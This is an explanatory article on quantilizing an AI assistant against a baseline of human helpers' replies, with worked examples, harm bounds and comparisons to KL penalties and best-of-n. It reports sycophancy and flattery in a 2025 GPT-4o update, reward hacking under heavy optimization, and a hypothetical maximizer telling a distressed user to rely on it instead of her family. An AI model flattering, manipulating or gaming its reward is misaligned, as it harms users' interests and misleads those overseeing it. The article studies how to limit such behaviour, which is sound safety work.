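# Quantilizing an AI assistant against the behavior of human helpers

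## What it means to quantilize an assistant

A quantilizer is a decision procedure that ranks the options a trusted source would produce and picks at random from the best-ranked fraction. It is a proposed alternative to a maximizer, which always picks the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. For a conversational assistant, the options are replies to a user, and the trusted source is good human helpers, such as counselors, friends or professionals. The assistant would give replies that a good helper might well have given, while favoring the ones that score better.

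The proposal responds to a problem with how companies train assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. A language model first learns from examples of ideal responses. It then writes replies to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Some of those signals can come from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People press thumbs-up for replies that flattered them as well as for replies that helped them, and the button records both the same way. Training on these ratings therefore tends to produce sycophancy, which means affirming or flattering users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant. It also reinforces manipulation wherever manipulation gets a good reaction.

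OpenAI ran into this in spring 2025. On April 24 and 25 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

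OpenAI's checks before release also erred toward user approval. A trial on a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI thus selected for approval twice, once in training and once in choosing what to release, although it did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data used in training.

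Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought that fully fixing the problem would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. More generally, users' approval of GPT-4o did not always match its benefit to them. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described it as a model that some users really loved and that was harming some users. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT that February. It had withdrawn the model once before and brought it back at users' request.

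Taylor's January 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* describes the general pattern, Goodhart's law, in which a measure that correlates with a goal often stops correlating with it at extreme values. A paperclip factory that makes more paperclips is usually worth more to its owner, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably a disaster. User approval plausibly works the same way. Most replies that people like are decent, but the best-liked ones include some that people like for reasons other than quality. One response is to look for a better score. Another is quantilization, which keeps the imperfect score but limits how strongly the system optimizes for it.

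### The procedure

The helper baseline is the probability distribution over replies that trusted human helpers would give in a situation. Taylor's general term for it is the base distribution. If one trusted helper in ten would answer a message with a certain reply, the baseline gives that reply a probability of 0.1. Replies are ranked by a proxy score, a measurable number such as predicted user approval or rated wellbeing. The score only approximates the real benefit of a reply, and any harm it does not capture is called the reply's hidden harm. The designer also picks q, a fraction between 0 and 1.

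A q-quantilizer samples from the helper baseline, restricted to the top fraction q as ranked by the proxy score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact rule, including what happens at the edge. Write H(r) for the baseline probability of a reply r, and Q(r) for the probability that the quantilizer gives it. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up baseline probabilities, until the total reaches q. Then:

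- for every reply above the cutoff, Q(r) = H(r) / q;
- the reply on the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over, so that everything sums to 1;
- for every reply below the cutoff, Q(r) = 0.

Above the cutoff, the score no longer matters. Replies that clear it keep the relative proportions they had among the helpers, even if one scores far higher than another. This is the main difference from a maximizer, and the quantilizer keeps these proportions because helpers know things the score leaves out. Few good helpers would tell a stranger to break with her family based on one message, and the baseline includes that restraint even if nobody wrote it down as a rule. Carey explicitly assumes that teachers may leave things out of their instructions, as long as their demonstrations supply what is missing.

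At q = 1, there is no filter, and the system imitates the helpers. As q approaches 0, the choice narrows to the highest-scoring reply that has any probability in the baseline, which is maximization over what helpers might say. In between, no reply becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the helpers. The safety argument depends on this limit on the density ratio, which is the probability that the system gives a reply divided by that reply's probability in the baseline.

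The helper baseline for real conversations covers too many possible replies to list, so a working system would need an imitator, a model trained to predict what human helpers would say. The system could draw many replies from the imitator, score them all, and return a random one from the top fraction q. Engineers already use a similar method called best-of-n, which draws n replies from a source and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

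### Ten replies to a distressed user

Suppose a user writes that her sister has canceled on her for the third time this month, that the two of them ended up shouting, and that she feels nobody is on her side. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) is the starting point for the range of replies below. Liu and colleagues trained crowdworkers to support people in distress and sorted the supporters' messages into seven named kinds plus a category for the rest. Replies 3 to 9 follow the seven named kinds. Replies 1 and 2 are flattery. Reply 10 gently challenges the user, a skill that Liu and colleagues left out because they judged it too difficult for people without professional experience. The probabilities and scores are made up for illustration. The proxy score is predicted approval out of 100.

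| | Reply | Helper baseline | Proxy score | 0.2-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "She's toxic. Cut her off." | 1% | 96 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | "You did nothing wrong at all." | 4% | 90 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | "I can tell how let down you feel." | 10% | 84 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | "You've kept trying with her, and that counts." | 15% | 78 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | "My brother and I went through this too." | 8% | 71 | 0 | 0 |
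| 6 | "What happened before the shouting?" | 22% | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | "So it seems that nobody takes your side?" | 14% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | "Maybe write to her once you've slept on it." | 14% | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | "There are mediation services for families." | 7% | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | "How might it have looked to her?" | 5% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect imitator gives each reply with the probability in the baseline column. Its most common reply is the open question, and one time in a hundred it tells the user to cut off her sister, because one helper in a hundred would. Its average score is about 65. The maximizer gives reply 1 every time and scores 96.

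For the 0.2-quantilizer, the top fifth is a fifth of the probability, which here covers more than two of the ten replies. Replies 1, 2 and 3 together account for 15% of what helpers say. The remaining 5% comes from reply 4, so only a third of that reply's 15% is included. Dividing each included share by 0.2 gives the probabilities in the table, and the average score is about 84.

Suppose reply 1 does 100 points of harm that the score doesn't count, because some users act on it and lose a sister, and the score is otherwise accurate. The expected uncounted harm is 1 point for the imitator, 5 for the quantilizer and 100 for the maximizer. Subtracting this from their expected scores leaves the imitator with about 64 points, the quantilizer with 79 and the maximizer with minus 4. The quantilizer keeps most of the maximizer's gain in score over the imitator, but its expected harm is five times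 the helpers', the most that is possible at q = 0.2.

The comparison depends heavily on what the helpers do, though. Suppose reply 2 is just as harmful as reply 1. Helpers give one of these two replies 5% of the time, but the quantilizer does so 25% of the time because flattery scores well. Its expected hidden harm rises to 25 points, and its net value falls to about 59, just below the imitator's 60. A quantilizer amplifies the helpers' faults that score well, so plain imitation is better when those faults are common enough.

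Reply 10 shows a different kind of loss. It might be what this user most needs to hear, but people seldom enjoy hearing it, so it scores lowest and the quantilizer never gives it. Even if it had scored highest, at q = 0.2 the system could give it at most 25% of the time, because only 5% of helpers would. The baseline's coverage is how much probability it gives to the replies one would like to find, and a quantilizer can do little to make up for low coverage.

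Smaller values of q bring the quantilizer closer to the maximizer. At q = 0.05 it gives reply 1 a fifth of the time and reply 2 otherwise, and at q = 0.01 it gives only reply 1. A maximizer free to write anything could give a reply worse than reply 1, such as telling the user that nobody understands her as well as the assistant does and that she should talk to it instead of her family. If no good helper would write that reply, its baseline probability is zero, and an exact quantilizer never gives it at any q, however high it scores.

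The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, can also express the distance from the helpers as a single number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the replies the system actually gives. In this example it is about 1.3 for the 0.2-quantilizer and 4.6 for the maximizer, using natural logarithms. Because it is an average, it can be small even when the ratio for a rare reply is large, whereas the quantilizer's cap applies to each reply separately. Best-of-n with five draws behaves much like the quantilizer here, giving reply 1 in 4.9% of cases. But about one time in six, all five draws fall below reply 4, and it returns a reply the quantilizer would have excluded.

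### Where the idea came from

The closest precedent for the helper baseline is Stuart Armstrong's proposal *The AI, the best human advisor*, on which Taylor drew. Armstrong imagined a digital copy of a human mind that has three weeks of subjective time to write investment advice, with perhaps a 0.1% chance of making its reader ten million dollars in a year. An AI could find advice that works almost every time. Armstrong proposed limiting the AI to messages that the human could plausibly have sent. He reasoned that a sensible human adviser is very unlikely to send a message that sets off a catastrophe, however lucrative. One commenter noted that allowing the AI to choose more improbable advice makes it more effective but also raises the chance of an outcome nobody wanted. The fraction q controls the same kind of tradeoff.

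Taylor first posted about quantilizers in September 2015, according to *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. A paper followed, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, for a February 2016 workshop in Phoenix whose proceedings AAAI published as *AI, Ethics, and Society*. The motive, according to MIRI's November 2015 announcement, *New paper*, is that a system that maximizes a score can cause great harm when the score omits something its operators care about. A maximizer told to make money on the stock market does not account for whether it crashes the market. One told to lower cancer rates might do it by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. If that plan is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it even when it scores very well.

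The announcement also suggests a possible base distribution, in which actions are weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The helper baseline is a narrower version that uses good helpers instead of people in general, and replies instead of actions.

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. Satisficing alone would not have protected the user in the example. A rule that accepts any reply scoring 80 or more lets the assistant answer "Cut her off" every time, because that reply scores 96. A similar objection in the announcement is that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do its work, since a maximizer would be very effective at meeting the threshold. Quantilization can avoid both problems, because it limits how often the system may do what the trusted source rarely does.

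### What remains to be settled

No published experiment appears to have tested an assistant that quantilizes over the replies of good human helpers, but some have tested parts of the proposal. Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tried several softened forms of best-of-n on a small language model, drawing up to 512 replies at a time. It found that a pessimistic correction to the score resisted reward hacking (high scores without the intended quality) better than softened selection did. That result is relevant to how to sample and score replies, but hardly to whether human helpers make a good baseline. The *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. For chat, that now seems too pessimistic about sampling and scoring replies, which is routine with language models,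 though a trustworthy distribution of helpers' replies is much harder to get.

Whether a quantilized assistant is worth building depends first on how well it limits harm. Taylor proved that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of its base distribution, but this guarantees little if the helpers themselves often cause harm. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which a long conversation may resemble. The decision also depends on how much benefit the assistant gives up by staying near what helpers would say, especially when the most useful reply is one they rarely think of. Finally, designers must decide which helpers to trust as the baseline and how to learn what they would say to a user they have never met.

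## The proven limit on harm from a single reply

Taylor's limit on harm takes only a few lines to prove. The hidden harm of a reply r, also called its hidden cost, is c(r). It can be zero for most replies and enormous for a few, but it can't be negative. As before, H(r) and Q(r) are the probabilities of r under the helper baseline and the quantilizer.

1. No reply becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the helpers. This follows directly from the sampling rule, except for the reply on the cutoff, which gets the leftover probability. The replies from the top down to and including that one hold at least a fraction q of the baseline, so the leftover is at most H(r)/q.
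2. Multiply both sides of Q(r) ≤ H(r)/q by c(r). Because c(r) is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction.
3. Add up over all replies:

Σ Q(r)c(r) ≤ (1/q) · Σ H(r)c(r)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. The right side is the helpers' expected hidden cost, divided by q.

The same formula limits how often the quantilizer gives a seriously harmful reply, if c(r) is 1 for such replies and 0 for the rest. If helpers give a seriously harmful reply once in 1,000 replies, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100 with q = 0.1, and at most once in 10 with q = 0.01.

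At q = 0.001 the limit is 100%, so the fault could appear in every reply. The bound doesn't constrain any fault whose baseline rate is q or more. This matters particularly for sycophancy. In the example of the distressed user, flattery makes up 5% of helpers' replies, so the 0.05-quantilizer could flatter every time. The guarantee is much more useful against blunders that trusted helpers almost never make than against habits they share.

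The bound holds for every kind of harm at once, including kinds nobody has thought of, so the proof doesn't require anyone to know which replies are harmful. The proof also doesn't require the score to be good. It does assume that a reply does the same harm whoever gives it, which may be false if users take an assistant's opinion of their sister more seriously than a friend's opinion of her.

The bound is also relative to how often the helpers do serious harm, so a designer who wants an absolute limit has to know that rate. To keep serious harm below 1 in 1,000 replies at q = 0.01, the helpers' rate must be below 1 in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent helper replies with no serious harm in any of them.

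Actual harm can be well below the limit. The quantilizer reaches the full factor of 1/q only if all the hidden harm lies in replies above the cutoff. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer's expected harm equals the helpers'. If harmful replies tend to score badly, as insults presumably do, filtering removes them and the expected harm falls. Flattery is close to the worst case because what makes it harmful also makes it score well.

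### Why no other strategy scores higher under the same limit

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizing gives up no more proxy score than it must to limit harm this way. The q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of all strategies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's, whatever the costs turn out to be.

The first step is to turn the limit on cost into a limit on how often a strategy gives each reply. Suppose a strategy gives some reply more than 1/q times as often as helpers do. If only that reply has a nonzero cost, the strategy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the baseline's. A strategy that satisfies the cost limit for every possible cost must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q.

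The remaining task is to assign probabilities to replies so that the average score is as high as possible. Each reply can have a probability of at most H(r)/q, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The quantilizer solves this by giving the best-scoring reply its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left.

Suppose an assistant instead imitates the helpers 96% of the time and picks the highest-scoring reply the other 4%. In the ten-reply example, it says "Cut her off" about 5% of the time, the same as the 0.2-quantilizer. But its average score is about 66, compared with the quantilizer's 84, because it makes only one reply more likely than it is among the helpers.

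The theorem's limit must hold whatever the costs turn out to be, so a designer who already knows that "Cut her off" is harmful can delete it and do better than the theorem's best strategy. The theorem is about the harms that remain after such known ones are removed.

### When the score also misses good things

The proof so far treats everything outside the score as harm. Carey drops that assumption in what he calls a robust reward problem. It has four parts: the available actions, an explicit reward (here the proxy score), a set of possible hidden rewards, and a distribution of human demonstrations (here the helper baseline). The true value of a reply is its score plus its hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The system is given the score but not the hidden reward.

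Without some restriction on the hidden reward, no strategy could guarantee anything. Carey assumes that the demonstrations are k-adequate, meaning that the helpers' average hidden reward is at least −k. Helpers may do some unmeasured harm, but their average net harm is at most k. The aim is then to find the strategy with the best worst case over all hidden rewards that meet this condition. That strategy depends on how extreme the hidden reward can be.

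| Hidden reward of any reply | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing, at a suitable q | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − (1/q − 1)c |
| Never below −c | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Top score − c, or helpers' average score − k |
| No limit either way | Imitating | Helpers' average score − k |

The first row extends Taylor's result, which is the case c = 0. If no hidden reward exceeds c, the shortfall from c is never negative, so the proof can use it as the cost in the 1/q bound. The helpers' average shortfall is at most c + k, so the quantilizer's is at most (c + k)/q, and rearranging gives the formula in the table. Carey also shows that a strategy has no guarantee if it sometimes gives a reply no helper would give, because the demonstrations don't limit how bad that reply might be.

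In the second row, harm is limited but unmeasured benefit is not, and the quantilizer does worse than the maximizer. In the worst case, every reply the quantilizer uses does the maximum harm, while the replies it filtered out have a large hidden benefit. The helpers give both kinds of reply, so they still look adequate on average. Since the quantilizer can do the maximum harm anyway, choosing the top-scoring reply would have been better.

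If the hidden reward has no upper or lower limit, even a slight departure from the helpers' behavior loses the guarantee. Any departure makes some reply more common and another less common. The hidden reward could be arbitrarily low for the first and arbitrarily high for the second without changing the helpers' average.

The good and the harm that a single reply from an assistant can do are both limited, but the limits are high. A bad answer to someone in crisis can contribute to a death, and a timely referral can prevent one. A high c makes the formula in the first row useless in practice. If hidden rewards can reach 100 points and q is 0.2, the term (1/q − 1)c alone subtracts 400 points from a score that only goes up to 100.

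Measuring hidden benefit and hidden cost separately gives a more useful comparison. If the helpers' expected hidden benefit is B and their expected hidden cost is C, then a quantilizer can at worst lose all of B and add (1/q − 1)C in harm, compared with imitating them. It is sure to do better than imitation if its gain in score is larger than B + (1/q − 1)C.

In the ten-reply example, suppose the referral to family mediation brings 100 points of benefit that the score misses, because some users who follow it up keep their relationship with a sister. Helpers give that reply 7% of the time, so B is 7 points. Only "Cut her off" does hidden harm, so C is 1 point. The 0.2-quantilizer never gives the referral, and it does 5 points of expected harm. It still does better than the imitator, with about 79 points to 71. If the referral were worth 300 points, the imitator would have 85 and the quantilizer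 would still have 79.

Records of how well clients do overall would not reveal this problem, because the helpers' good and bad outcomes may offset each other, while the quantilizer filters out the good ones and keeps the bad. With the 100-point referral, the helpers' hidden reward is 6 points on balance, which suggests no hidden harm, but the quantilizer's is minus 5. MIRI mentions a related weakness, which is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

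Designers can partly fix this by adding known benefits to the score, for example by ranking a referral highly whenever a user mentions self-harm. Warmth is harder to add. Approval ratings probably capture some of it, but a score based on whether the user's problem was solved could filter out replies that help mainly by keeping her company. Taylor's theorem assumes that the score leaves out only harm, which seems too optimistic for everyday conversation. The 1/q limit on harm still holds, but it no longer implies that the user is better off.

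### Why a KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee

Developers already keep trained models near a reference, but usually with a penalty instead of a cap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common setup for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the replies and a reference model supplies a KL penalty. The system maximizes

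average score − β × KL divergence from the reference,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines alignment in much the same way and notes that smaller penalties go with more reward hacking.

If the reference is the helper baseline, the best policy under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to H(r) · exp(U(r)/β), where U(r) is the reply's score. Unlike a quantilizer, this policy favors higher scores even among the top replies. With β = 7 in the ten-reply example, its average score is about 85, close to the 0.2-quantilizer's 84, and its KL divergence from the helpers is about 1.1, slightly less than the quantilizer's 1.3. But it gives the reply "Cut her off" 16% of the time, compared with 5% for the quantilizer, so it does three times the expected hidden harm despite being closer to the helpers by KL divergence,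 which is an averaged measure.

The gap can be much larger for rare replies. Suppose helpers give a certain disastrous reply once in a million times, and a system gives it once in a hundred times but otherwise behaves exactly like the helpers. The system's density ratio for that reply is 10,000, so the expected harm from it is 10,000 times the helpers'. Yet the KL divergence is only about 0.08, because the logarithm of 10,000 is about 9 and the disastrous reply gets 1% of the weight in the average. A 0.2-quantilizer would give the reply at most five times in a million.

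How much this matters depends on the score's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as true value plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if scores under the reference are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy can have an enormous score and be no more useful than the reference, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

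The construction moves a small amount of probability to extreme scores. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, which makes the average score 1.5. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% brings the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 gives about the same average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. But the density ratio for the favored replies is ten trillion under this second policy, compared with ten million under the first. A tighter limit on KL divergence would rule out the first policy but still permit the second.

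Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as that limit approaches zero. If error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the policy's true value grow without limit, so optimizing harder for an imperfect score is a good idea.

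Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the units of text a language model works with) and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but found none that would raise the average score much with only a small increase in KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point.

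That is reassuring about extreme errors, but independence is a bigger problem. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it. In their simple example, true value follows a bell curve, and the score is exactly right for very good and very bad replies but has a large random error, averaging zero, for middling ones. The score is unbiased and nothing is heavy-tailed, yet selecting for higher and higher scores returns the average true value to that of an ordinary reply, because nearly all the highest scores come from lucky errors on middling replies. Flattery is a similar case, since flattering replies get higher approval ratings than they deserve. Such dependence would also explain why earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found quality declining under heavy optimization even though reward models look light-tailed.

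Quantilizers can have these problems too. Choosing at random among replies that score above a threshold is quantilization, with q equal to the baseline's probability of passing the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has heavy enough tails compared with it, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the baseline's. A very small q can therefore remove nearly all the protection without improving the average true value. Unlike a KL limit, any fixed q keeps the average hidden cost within 1/q times the helpers' average, whatever the shape of the tails, as long as the helpers' average is finite.

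### Penalties that control the density ratio

Researchers have since worked on penalties that respond more strongly to high density ratios. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL penalties are too weak to prevent overoptimization, in which a model's real quality falls while its measured reward rises. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. That average is about 4 for the 0.2-quantilizer in the ten-reply example. It is about 101 for the system that gives the one-in-a-million reply 1% of the time, so the chi-squared penalty is much larger for that system, even though its KL divergence is only 0.08.

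Adding the chi-squared term also limits the worst case. If scores run from 0 to R, Huang and colleagues show that the optimal policy's density ratio can be as high as about exp(R/β) with a KL penalty alone, but only about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, with the chi-squared term. For scores out of 100 and β = 7, these expressions equal about 1.6 million and 15. A bounded score, such as an approval rating, therefore gives a KL-penalized assistant some limit on harm, though possibly a very loose one.

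Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address heavy tails in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* using Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to high density ratios. At infinite order, the measure is the logarithm of the highest ratio. The Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so a limit on the highest ratio also limits the KL divergence, but not the other way around.

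Maximizing the score while limiting the infinite-order divergence to log(1/q) gives a q-quantilizer. For a finite order α, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy gives each reply scoring above some threshold t a probability proportional to H(r) · (U(r) − t)^(1/(α − 1)), and gives replies below the threshold no probability. As α grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero, and every reply above the threshold gets nearly the same multiplier on H(r), as it would in a quantilizer.

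Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the divergence of any order above 1 also limits how far the average score can rise, even for many heavy-tailed scores. Their theorem requires the tail to shrink at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. It therefore doesn't cover power laws such as the 1/t³ example, which the quantilizer's cap can handle.

They also tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model guided the training, and a stronger one stood in for true quality. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing the ranking of the replies. Under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the model moved away from its reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Higher-order penalties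 kept the two scores better aligned. Exaggerating the scores would not have affected an exact quantilizer, because it uses only the ranking. Errors that change the ranking, such as putting flattery above an honest question, would still affect it.

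## Calculating the benefit given up at each setting

A smaller q raises the average score but loosens the limit on expected harm, which is 1/q times the helpers' own. How much the score rises depends on how the scores of the helpers' replies are distributed. The calculation is simplest if they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The figures for that case illustrate the tradeoff, but a real assistant's would differ.

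Measure each score in standard deviations above the helpers' average. Let z be the cutoff that a fraction q of the helpers' replies exceed, and let φ(x) = exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) be the normal density. The quantilizer's average score is the average of x above the cutoff. Because the derivative of −φ(x) is xφ(x), the integral of xφ(x) from z upward is φ(z), so

average score = φ(z)/q.

For q = 0.1, the cutoff is about 1.28 and the density there is about 0.175. Dividing that density by q gives 1.75. Since the helpers average zero on this scale, 1.75 is also the gain over plain imitation.

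The gain in real benefit is smaller than the gain in score, because the two are only partly correlated. If score and benefit are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a reply that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected benefit ρ standard deviations above average. The expected gain in benefit is then ρ · φ(z)/q standard deviations.

| q | Limit on hidden cost, compared with the helpers' | Gain in score | Gain in real benefit if ρ = 0.5 |
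|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Most of the gain in score comes from the first reductions in q. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds about 0.9 standard deviations of score but makes the limit on harm ten times looser. Picking the best of 1,000 helper replies would score about 3.24, about 1.5 standard deviations more than a 0.1-quantilizer. At a correlation of 0.5, the 0.1-quantilizer therefore gives up about 0.75 standard deviations of real benefit.

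The discount assumes that the correlation is equally strong everywhere, including among the highest scores. Flattery violates this assumption because it is most common where approval is highest. A designer can check the assumption by having experts judge a sample of replies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, the gain in any quantity, including real benefit, equals the covariance between that quantity and the policy's density ratio across the reference's replies. This identity also holds for quantilizers, so a designer can estimate the gain from scored samples before building the system.

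### The best q for a given hidden cost

Suppose the helpers' expected hidden cost is k, measured in discounted standard deviations (ρ times the standard deviation of real benefit). A k of 0.047 could mean, for example, that one reply in 1,000 does 47 units of harm. In the worst case, the quantilizer multiplies the cost by the full 1/q, and its net value is

(φ(z) − k)/q.

A small increase in q changes φ(z) by z times that increase. Setting the derivative of the net value to zero therefore gives

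k = φ(z) − qz.

Putting this back into the formula shows that the net value at the best q equals z. The designer should therefore lower the cutoff until the next reply is worth no more than the average net value so far, since adding a reply raises that average only if the reply is worth more.

| q | Best if k is about | Net value if k = 0.047 | Net value if k = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
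| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | 1.12 | −0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.0034 | −2.03 | −11.33 |

A q that is too small is much worse than one that is too large. If k is 0.047, a designer who picks 0.2 instead of 0.1 loses about a tenth of the net value, while one who picks 0.01 does far worse than plain imitation, which has a net value of −0.047. Hidden costs are hard to measure, and a designer who underestimated k by a factor of three would be better off at 0.2 than at 0.1. Uncertainty about k is therefore a reason to choose a larger q.

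The best q is also larger when the score is less accurate. If the correlation is half as strong, the same harm equals twice as many discounted standard deviations, so k rises from 0.047 to 0.095 and the best q rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

This calculation uses the worst case for harm. If harm had nothing to do with the score, filtering more strictly would always help. But the calculation leaves out benefits that the score doesn't measure, such as the value of a referral.

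### Scores that don't follow a bell curve

The rule for the best q works for any distribution of scores. The designer lowers the cutoff until k equals the average amount by which the helpers' replies exceed it, counting replies below the cutoff as zero. The best q depends heavily on the upper tail of the distribution.

| Distribution of scores | Gain at q = 0.5 | Gain at q = 0.1 | Gain at q = 0.01 | Best q if k = 0.047 |
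|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.17 |
| Normal | 0.80 | 1.75 | 2.67 | 0.10 |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 0.05 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ | 0.45 | 2.00 | 6.31 | 0.02 |

Approval ratings have a maximum, so they probably belong near the top of this table. In the ten-reply example, one standard deviation is about 15 points. The gain is 1.50 standard deviations at q = 0.1, slightly below the uniform figure, and 2.06 at q = 0.01, between the uniform and normal figures. The effect of a maximum is more extreme for a score with only two values. If 60% of helpers' replies would get a thumbs-up, a 0.6-quantilizer gets one every time, and a smaller q can't improve on that.

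The power law seems to favor a very small q, but only if extreme scores reflect real benefit instead of heavy-tailed errors. Even with an accurate score, q should never shrink to zero if there is any hidden cost and the helpers' average score is finite. As q approaches zero, the worst-case cost grows in proportion to 1/q, which is faster than the average score grows.

The distribution also varies from one message to the next. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated how many of a model's replies to each of 500 prompts scored close to the maximum, and found large differences. According to their analysis, a system should select cautiously when many replies score near the maximum, since it is likely to choose replies that the score overrates, and can select more aggressively when high scores are rare. Their method adjusts how aggressively it selects for each prompt. In a test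 with up to 1,024 replies per prompt, it kept quality high, while best-of-n eventually got worse and a fixed cautious rule stopped improving early. The test used a second reward model as a proxy for true quality, and Hsu and colleagues note that their estimates can be unreliable with fewer than 50 replies.

A quantilizer could vary q in a similar way. If q never falls below 0.1, for example, the expected harm stays within ten times that of the helpers, even if the system picks q after seeing the scores.

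### Best-of-n as a practical approximation

Best-of-n draws n drafts from an imitator and keeps the highest-scoring one. It can return a given reply only if at least one draft is that reply, which happens with probability at most n times the reply's baseline probability. Its density ratio therefore never exceeds n, so its expected hidden cost is at most n times the helpers'. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit.

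Best-of-n gains slightly less than a 1/n-quantilizer. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten drafts averages 1.54 standard deviations above the helpers' mean, compared with 1.75 for the 0.1-quantilizer. The best of 100 drafts averages 2.51, compared with 2.67 for the 0.01-quantilizer. Best-of-n gains less because sometimes none of its drafts is in the top 1/n of the baseline, which has a 35% chance of happening with ten drafts.

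Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyze a method that comes closer to a true quantilizer. They penalize a policy by how far its density ratios exceed a limit M, and prove that the best policy under this penalty samples from the reference restricted to the top 1/M of scores, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. A system can approximate it by choosing at random from the top fraction q of a batch, such as the best ten of 100 drafts for q = 0.1.

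The density ratio under this method never exceeds M, however many drafts the system draws, whereas each additional draft in best-of-n loosens the limit on harm. With 100 drafts and q = 0.1, the average score is about 1.73, and the system returns a reply from outside the top tenth about 12% of the time. This is a modest improvement over best-of-ten for ten times as many drafts, so best-of-ten may be good enough when speed matters. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also describes a tradeoff between reward and the resources used to generate drafts, with diminishing returns from each extra draft.

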